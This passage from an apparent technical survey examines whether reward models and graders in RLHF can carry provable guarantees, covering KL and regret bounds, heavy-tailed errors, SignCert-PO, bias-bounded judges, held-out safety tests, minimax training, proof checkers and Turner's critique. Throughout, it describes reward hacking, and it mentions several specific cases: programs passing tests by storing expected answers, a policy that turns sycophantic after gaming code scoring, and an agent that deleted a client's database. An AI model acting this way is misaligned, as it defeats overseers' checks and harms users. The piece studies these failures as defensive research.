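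A logged KL value can also be misleading. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a model on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, the training reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%, and the logged KL stayed below 0.01. If that were the KL divergence for whole responses, the 17-point fall would be hard to explain, because Pinsker's inequality limits the change in any event's probability to √(KL/2), which is about 6 percentage points at the logged value of 0.00725.

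With only 84 questions, chance may account for part of the difference. The log may also record an average per token, in which case the total for a 300-token response would be about 2.2. Anyone relying on a KL guarantee has to check whether the software reports the average or the total. The fall in accuracy itself was not just noise, since the fully trained model lost 43 points on a larger set of 320 questions.

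### Low average error and low regret

Regret is the difference in true quality between the best policy in Π and the policy that training selects. If average score and average quality differ by at most ε for every policy in Π, then the policy with the highest average score has a regret of at most 2ε. Its quality is at most ε below its score, its score is at least as high as the best policy's score, and the best policy's score is at most ε below the best policy's quality.

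Training a reward model doesn't establish this condition, because it reduces the average error on a fixed collection of outputs. Suppose scores and quality both run from 0 to 1. One worthless output makes up a millionth of the training distribution and scores 1. The reward model scores every other output correctly, and the best of them has a quality of 0.99. The average error is one millionth, but an unrestricted policy that maximises the score always writes the worthless output, so its regret is 0.99.

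The average size of the error on the reference model's outputs, δ, limits regret if there is a cap on how much more likely a policy can make any output. If no policy in Π makes any output more than n times as likely as the reference model does, the average error under each policy is at most nδ, and the regret is at most 2nδ. With δ at one in a million and n = 1,000, the bound on regret is 0.002. With a more realistic δ of 0.05, the bound reaches 1 at n = 10 and is useless from there on.

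*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2023 theorem by Zhu and others that also depends on which outputs the data cover. The theorem assumes that the true reward is a linear function of known features. Under this assumption, a policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail even though the fit converges to the true reward as data accumulate. A policy trained on a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the reward succeeds if the comparisons cover the relevant outputs.

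A guarantee for every possible policy is much harder to obtain. Aouad and colleagues also cite 2022 work by Skalse and others on "unhackable" rewards, where raising the proxy reward never lowers the true one. Apart from trivial cases, this requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a highly capable agent that knows its environment and exactly maximises a fixed, imperfect reward for outcomes. In the situations it considers, random behaviour is fairly harmless, but optimising an unrelated reward does much worse. The paper proves that, under these conditions, a safe reward would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about what people want. It also shows that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still gives valuable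 results. For the policy-level guarantee, this means making Π smaller instead of making the reward model nearly perfect.

Aouad and colleagues calculate how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They assume that the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, that the reference policy ignores those rewards, and that nobody uses knowledge of them to choose which pairs to compare. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the average gain in true reward is then at most

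σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all responses that are possible answers to a given prompt. Raising K beyond the logarithm of the data therefore cannot raise this limit. If p = 1 and data are the constraint, doubling the limit means going from a thousand comparisons to about eight trillion.

They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached followed √(log M) closely, although log M fitted about equally well for their smallest reward models. The formula gives developers an upper limit on the possible gain, but a particular reward model may achieve much less or make the policy worse.

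### Errors with heavy tails

A KL limit does give a useful guarantee if the reward model's largest errors are rare enough. Let e(x) = r(x) − q(x) be the error, and suppose that on the reference model's outputs it has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. An inequality that Aouad and colleagues use in their proof then shows that every policy within a KL divergence of K has an average error of at most

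s · √(2K)

For best-of-1,000, this bound is 3.44s. If the scores are also normally distributed, selecting the best of 1,000 raises the average score by about 3.24 standard deviations of the score. When the errors vary half as much as the scores, true quality must therefore rise by at least 1.5 of those standard deviations. When the errors vary as much as the scores, the bound allows quality to fall.

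*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this protection disappears when scores on the reference model's outputs have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. The theorem also assumes that these scores have a finite average and depend only on the finished text. For any target average score and any KL limit above zero, some policy then meets the target while staying within the limit. If true quality has a light tail, so that the heavy tail comes from the errors, the average quality of such policies approaches a value no higher than the reference model's as the KL divergence shrinks to zero.

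The proof uses a policy that makes extremely high scores slightly more common. Suppose a score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t of at least 1. A policy can raise the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%, which adds at least 10 to the average score at a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead raises the probability of scores above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000, it also adds at least 10, but at a KL divergence of only about 0.0003. With a normal distribution, very high scores are so rare that the KL divergence needed for the same gain increases as t grows.

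The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training more often won't find them. They also found little sign of heavy tails in the open reward models they examined. For example, Starling 7B-alpha's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. But a sample of that size provides little evidence about outputs as rare as one in a billion.

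Kwa and colleagues also give conditions under which optimisation is safe. If error and quality are independent, both have light tails, quality has no upper limit and the score varies continuously, then the optimal policy's average quality grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens. This does not match the experiments, in which true quality eventually falls. Gao and colleagues similarly point out that their gold score would always rise with the proxy score if the errors were independent normal noise. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the mismatch is that the errors depend on quality.

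Even if the error has light tails and averages zero, quality may not keep rising with the score unless the error is independent of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when quality lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Almost all of the highest scores then come from outputs with a quality of at most 1, because only those can have large errors. Kwa and colleagues say average quality approaches 0 as selection becomes stricter, but calculating the limit from their distributions gives 1. With either value, average quality stops improving while the score rises without limit.

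A developer can rule out heavy tails by compressing scores into a fixed range, which smoothing a score requires anyway. This prevents unlimited gains from extreme scores, but the KL limit still doesn't cap the probability of individual errors.

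## Other guarantees that can be had for a grader

Researchers have also proved guarantees for graders that don't rely on a ball of altered outputs around each response. Some concern the reward model's weights or the finished policy, and others come from replacing the reward model with a program that checks an exactly defined property. Optimisation changes which responses the policy writes, a difficulty that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes and that all of these guarantees face.

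### Varying the reward model's weights

The certificate that Ono and colleagues built by varying the reward model's weights belongs to a training method called SignCert-PO. Most reward models end in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn a prompt and response into a list of numbers h, called features, and the last layer computes the score w·h + b. When the policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, the advantage A of a response is its score minus the group's average score. If h̄ is the average of the group's features, then

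A = w · (h − h̄)

because b cancels. Changing w by δ changes A by δ·(h − h̄), which is at most ‖δ‖₂‖h − h̄‖₂ in size. The sign of A therefore stays the same until the weights have moved by

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖₂

This is the same calculation that gave the linear classifier with w = (3, 4) a radius of 4, except that the weights now vary and the input stays fixed. It needs no sampling.

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, which gives the advantage under the worst change of length ε to the weights. If a response has an advantage of 0.4 and its features lie a distance of 2 from the average, its radius Δ is 0.2, and ε = 0.1 halves the update. At a distance of 8, Δ would be 0.05 and the multiplier would be −1, so training would push the response down as hard as ordinary training would have pushed it up. Ono and colleagues expect exploits to look like this second case. They argue that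 wordy or template-like responses often score highly for spurious reasons and have unusual features, so their radius is small despite a large advantage.

The proof does not determine how large ε should be. Ono and colleagues set it in each batch so that a chosen share of the responses have a radius below ε. In one comparison they set that share at 40%, so training reverses the update for 40% of the responses however accurate the reward model is. The formula also gives odd results for nearly average responses. With a feature distance of 2 and ε = 0.1, it changes an advantage of 0.01 to −0.19 and an advantage of −0.01 to 0.19.

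The radius Δ is exact only for changes to the last layer. For changes to the whole network, Ono and colleagues give an approximate radius that is never larger than Δ, so Δ can overstate how stable the sign is. Δ is still useful for ranking responses by stability. When they perturbed all the weights at random, responses with a larger Δ tended to keep their sign more often, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

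Their experiments use a stronger model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues did. The table shows how often that model preferred the policy's response to a human-written one, on a summarisation task and on general instructions.

| Method | Summaries: Pythia 1B | Summaries: Qwen2.5 1.5B | Summaries: Pythia 2.8B | Summaries: Qwen2.5 3B | Instructions: Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions: Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
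| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| UWO: three reward models, with a penalty when they disagree | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO: a change to reward model training | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| AdvPO: pessimistic scores from one reward model | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
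| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

On instruction following, ordinary reinforcement learning left both policies worse than before training. SignCert-PO has the highest win rate in five of the six columns, but its lead is clear in only two, at 13 and 10 percentage points. The other three leads are between 1 and 3 points, about as much as results vary between training runs. Many of the competing figures come from a single run. For every method, Ono and colleagues chose the settings that scored best with the stronger model. That makes the comparison fair, but a developer who had such a model could use it as the grader instead.

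SignCert-PO takes no longer per step than ordinary training. It still needs a KL penalty, because quality collapsed under both methods when the penalty was very weak. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses fell towards 50%, the level of guessing, under ordinary training, but stayed at about 60% with SignCert-PO.

A stable sign can still be wrong, because the correct weights may lie further away than Δ or may not exist. If the features do not record whether a medical answer is true, no last layer can reward truth. If the reward model strongly favours long answers, a long, false answer can have a large advantage and a large radius. Ono and colleagues cite a similar finding that a policy can still exploit a group of reward models when they all share the same error.

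One badly wrong score can also reverse the signs of other responses' scores relative to the average. Take four responses with true qualities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and suppose the reward model scores the worst one 1.8 and the others correctly. The average rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the worst response is the only one above average. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address errors in the size of a score.

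### Bounding a judge's sensitivity to irrelevant changes

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer a statistical guarantee for a language model that acts as the grader. It limits how far irrelevant changes, such as different formatting, typically move the scores. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Have the judge score a fixed batch of prompts and responses.
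2. Make altered copies of the batch, each with one item reformatted or reworded in a way that should not matter, and score those too.
3. Compute s, the root-mean-square distance between the original list of scores and the altered lists.
4. If s is too large, shrink all scores towards a central value. Then add a limited amount of Gaussian noise.

Write M(D) for the final scores of the batch D and M(D') for those of a randomly altered copy. The guarantee is

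Pr( ‖M(D) − M(D')‖₂ > τ ) ≤ δ

and it requires τ to exceed s√(2/δ). For δ = 0.01, τ has to be more than 14 times s.

The noise resembles that used in differential privacy, a method for hiding individual records in published statistics, but it does not help to meet this bound. On average it moves the two lists of scores further apart, so the theorem limits how much noise can be added. Without noise, Markov's inequality gives the same guarantee whenever s is at most τ√δ, which is easier to satisfy. Meeting the bound therefore depends on having a judge that is already stable or on shrinking the scores. Shrinking every score halfway to the centre halves s, but it also halves the difference between a good response and a bad one. A judge that gives every response the same score satisfies the bound perfectly, as the constant classifier did for certificates.

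Shrinking keeps the scores in the same order. In tests with four judges on a benchmark of 500 difficult chat questions, Feuer and colleagues report a correlation of 61% to 99% between the final and original rankings. The paper gives τ as 0.5 in its abstract and 0.05 in its list of settings, so it is unclear how strong the guarantee was in these tests.

The guarantee is conditional on the batch and the program that generates the alterations. The only harm it measures is change in the judge's own scores. Feuer and colleagues say that they make no claim about accuracy, and that the guarantee covers an unknown bias only if its effect is no larger than the effects they measured. They estimate s from a finite sample, and if the estimate is too low, the true failure rate can exceed δ.

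The larger problem for reinforcement learning is that the bound is an average over random alterations. Feuer and colleagues chose an average because they considered worst-case analysis too conservative for judges. With δ = 0.01, one alteration in a hundred can move the scores by more than τ, with no limit on how much more. A policy could learn to produce that alteration every time, even though random reformatting would rarely produce it. The policy also writes a new batch at every step, so the developer would have to keep repeating the measurement.

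Feuer and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one, Trust or Escalate, whose guarantee is closer to a statement about true quality. Its judge compares two responses and, when its confidence is low, abstains or passes the case to a stronger judge. When it answers, its choice matches human judgment with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee requires human-labelled comparisons of the same kind of responses that the judge will see later, but training the policy changes those responses.

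### Testing the finished policy

A developer can avoid that mismatch by testing what the policy writes after training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) bases a guarantee on such a test. Its method, HC-RLHF, uses two graders trained on human comparisons, a reward model that scores helpfulness and a cost model that scores harm.

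They first set aside some of the prompts. On the rest, they train the policy to raise its reward while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost below a limit. The policy then answers the m reserved prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a standard statistical test gives an upper bound on the policy's average cost:

U = (average cost) + t · (standard deviation of cost) / √m

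Here t comes from Student's t distribution and is about 1.28 for δ = 0.1 and a large m. If U is at most zero, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of returning a policy whose true average cost is above zero is at most δ.

Suppose the answers have an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 5. With 1,000 prompts, U is about −0.3 and the policy passes. With 100 prompts, U is about 0.15 and the policy fails, because the sample is too small to rule out an average cost above zero. The test assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples. If costs lie within a fixed range, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound without that assumption.

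This guarantee covers the policy's responses after optimisation, which none of the certificates for fixed inputs do. But it measures harm with the cost model, which the policy was already optimised against in training. If the policy has learned to write harmful answers that the cost model scores as harmless, the test scores them as harmless too.

The cost model's zero point is also arbitrary, because Chittepu and colleagues train the model with the Bradley-Terry loss alone. They leave out terms that an earlier method, Safe RLHF, used to raise the cost of harmful responses and lower the cost of harmless ones. Subtracting 10 from every cost would not change the Bradley-Terry loss but could make a failing policy pass.

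The test concerns an average, so it can also miss rare disasters. If 99% of answers have a cost of −1 and 1% have a cost of 50, the average is −0.49. Chittepu and colleagues add that the guarantee assumes the same mix of prompts after deployment. It could fail if users rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

In 30 runs with δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that the cost model measured as unsafe. If the failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would happen about 4% of the time, so the result supports the theorem. However, every policy passed the safety test, so these runs include no case of the test rejecting a bad one. In a separate comparison with one run at each of five cost limits, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and more harmful on 29.

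A developer could remove the dependence on the cost model by having people judge the reserved answers. If people found no harm in 299 randomly chosen answers, the developer could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the policy's answers to such prompts are harmful. This is practical for one finished policy, but not for every step of training. Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. If a developer independently tested 20 unsafe policies, each with a 10% chance of passing, there would be an 88% chance that at least one passed.

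### Training a reward model against its optimiser

The minimax approach of Dann and colleagues looks for exploitable errors while the developer can still correct them. For a learned simulator, a second network, the critic, learns where the simulator's predictions differ from reality. An adversarial policy then learns to reach those places, the simulator trains on real data collected there, and the process repeats.

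The adversarial policy's reward is the simulator's error at each step. Dann and colleagues prove that the gap between any policy's real and simulated value is at most a constant times the highest total error that a policy can collect. A developer can therefore look for the worst policy with ordinary reinforcement learning.

In one illustration, an agent had to pass through a narrow gap with a strong wind. Random exploration rarely reached the gap, so the first simulator predicted the wind there badly. The critic identified this, and the next rounds of data collection concentrated on the gap.

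On five control tasks, the method reduced prediction error in the regions that matter most by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20, compared with ordinary training on a fixed dataset that undersampled those regions. On one task, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076 because the simulator became less accurate elsewhere. In a second experiment, new policies trained entirely inside the method's simulators performed close to the best possible level in the real environment on all four tasks, whereas policies from the comparison simulators failed on three.

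The proof has a condition that is hard to meet for text. Let κ be the largest factor by which any policy can make a situation more common than it is in the training data. The bound on the gap is proportional to κ times the average error on those data. The factor κ is the same kind of cap as n in the earlier regret bound, and it is infinite if a policy can write something the data could never contain. Dann and colleagues call κ the "critical bottleneck". Their convergence theorem also assumes that both players use algorithms with guaranteed long-run performance, and training large neural networks does not provide that guarantee.

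For a reward model, the adversarial policy's reward would be the score r(x) minus the true quality q(x), so people would have to judge each strange output it found.

Two experimental methods use parts of this idea without proving a bound. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trains reward models on adversarial examples and then trains policies against them. A language model judge preferred these policies to one trained with an ordinary reward model, and they tended to stay closer to the reference model. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy to exploit a fixed reward model and a second network, the auditor, to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal features. During normal training, the method then reduces the reward for any response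 that the auditor rates as suspicious. This makes the auditor part of the grader, so training still rewards exploits that the auditor misses.

### Proof checkers and test suites

For some tasks, a developer can replace the reward model with a program that checks the output exactly. A proof checker such as Lean takes a mathematical statement and a proposed proof, both in a formal language, and tests whether each step follows from the rules. If the checker has no bugs, then

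for every x that the checker accepts, property P holds

where P is that x proves the statement. This covers every possible output, so it needs no radius and does not depend on what the policy was trained on. The policy can search as hard as it likes, and it will never get a false statement accepted. A learned reward model would need this kind of guarantee with true quality in place of P.

The remaining risk is that P differs from what the developer wants. Suppose the developer asks for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that specification. The developer also has to specify that the output must contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

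Such gaps can be hard to see. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone testing whether a policy would "prove" a falsehood might ask for a natural number other than 5 that gives 0 when 5 is subtracted from it, and the policy could correctly answer 3. The certificate for handwritten digits that failed against human labels is a real example of a correct proof with an unsuitable specification.

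A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Passing proves only that the program is right on those inputs. A program can pass 100 tests by storing their expected answers. Keeping the tests secret and drawing them at random prevents this. It also allows the same statistical argument as for the 299 answers, but only for inputs like those in the tests.

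A test suite also misses effects that nobody thought to test for. Feuer and colleagues mention a 2025 incident in which an AI agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a client company's database. A suite that checks only whether a program returns the right values would not detect such damage.

Learning to exploit a grader on one task may also affect a policy's behaviour on others. Beigi and colleagues found that a policy trained to game the scoring of code became more sycophantic (more inclined to tell users what they want to hear), although it received no direct reward for this. An error in a narrow specification could therefore affect behaviour outside the task it covers.

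Exact checkers work best when a specification is much easier to write than a solution, as is often the case in mathematics and for well-defined parts of programs. Nobody has a formal definition of a kind reply or a fair summary, so developers use reward models to grade them.

### Doing without a robust grader

Alex Turner, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), argued in 2022 that alignment should not depend on a grader that no plan can fool. He was arguing against a design in which one part of a system proposes plans and is motivated to get the highest possible grade from another, which gives the system a reason to look for the grader's mistakes. The more capable the system is, the more plans it can consider, and the grader has to be right about all of them.

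Turner's alternative is an agent that cares about the outcome itself. In one illustration, a child wants to do whatever his mother would rate as hard work, so misleading her serves his purpose as well as working does. A second child wants to work hard. His idea of hard work may be imprecise, but he has no reason to look for situations where it would be wrong, and he will try to avoid distractions he foresees. On this view, values guide an agent's search for plans rather than being the target of that search, so they do not have to withstand every possible input.

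CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023) summarises a related essay by Turner, who criticises the strategy of writing a nearly perfect objective, training an AI on it and making the AI care only about that objective. Turner argues that each step adds a serious and unnecessary difficulty or rests on an unnecessary assumption.

Critics replied that this moves the problem elsewhere, because someone still has to give the agent the right values. A developer who wants an agent to make diamonds might accidentally reward it for making pictures of diamonds. An agent that came to value the pictures would pursue them just as effectively, without having to fool anyone. The critics also argued that a grader does not have to be perfect if its remaining errors are too hard for the agent to exploit, and that better grading would help instil the right values.

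Turner answered that small differences in values do less harm than small errors in a grader. Two people who love diamonds but prefer different colours would both make diamonds, but one badly overrated plan is enough to mislead an agent that searches for the highest grade. The critics accepted that such minor differences are harmless, but worried about values directed at the wrong thing altogether. Neither side had an experiment that could settle which mistake is easier to avoid.

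The argument has limited bearing on reward models, because Turner applies it to what a trained agent is trying to achieve, not to the use of scores during training. Even if a policy finishes reinforcement learning without aiming for a high score, each overrated response it produced during training made similar responses more likely. If Turner is right, the reward model does not need to be accurate on every possible output, but it still has to be accurate on those the policy produces during training.

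### The options compared

| Option | What varies | What the proof establishes | What remains assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignCert-PO (Ono and colleagues) | The reward model's last-layer weights | The response stays on the same side of the group's average score | Correct weights exist and lie within the radius |
| Bias-bounded evaluation (Feuer and colleagues) | One item in a fixed batch, altered at random | The judge's scores rarely move by more than τ | The original scores are right, and the policy does not seek out the exceptions |
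| Held-out safety test (Chittepu and colleagues) | The sample of test prompts | The method returns a policy with too high an average cost with probability at most δ | The cost model measures harm correctly, and later prompts resemble the test prompts |
| Minimax training (Dann and colleagues) | The policy | Real and predicted value differ by a limited amount for every policy considered | The data cover everything those policies do, and someone can measure the true value |
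| Proof checker | The proposed proof, without limit | The formal statement is true | The statement says what the developer meant, and the checker has no bugs |
| Test suite | The program, without limit | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | The tests represent all other inputs and every effect that matters |
| An agent that does not seek high grades (Turner) | Nothing | Nothing | Training gives the agent the intended values |
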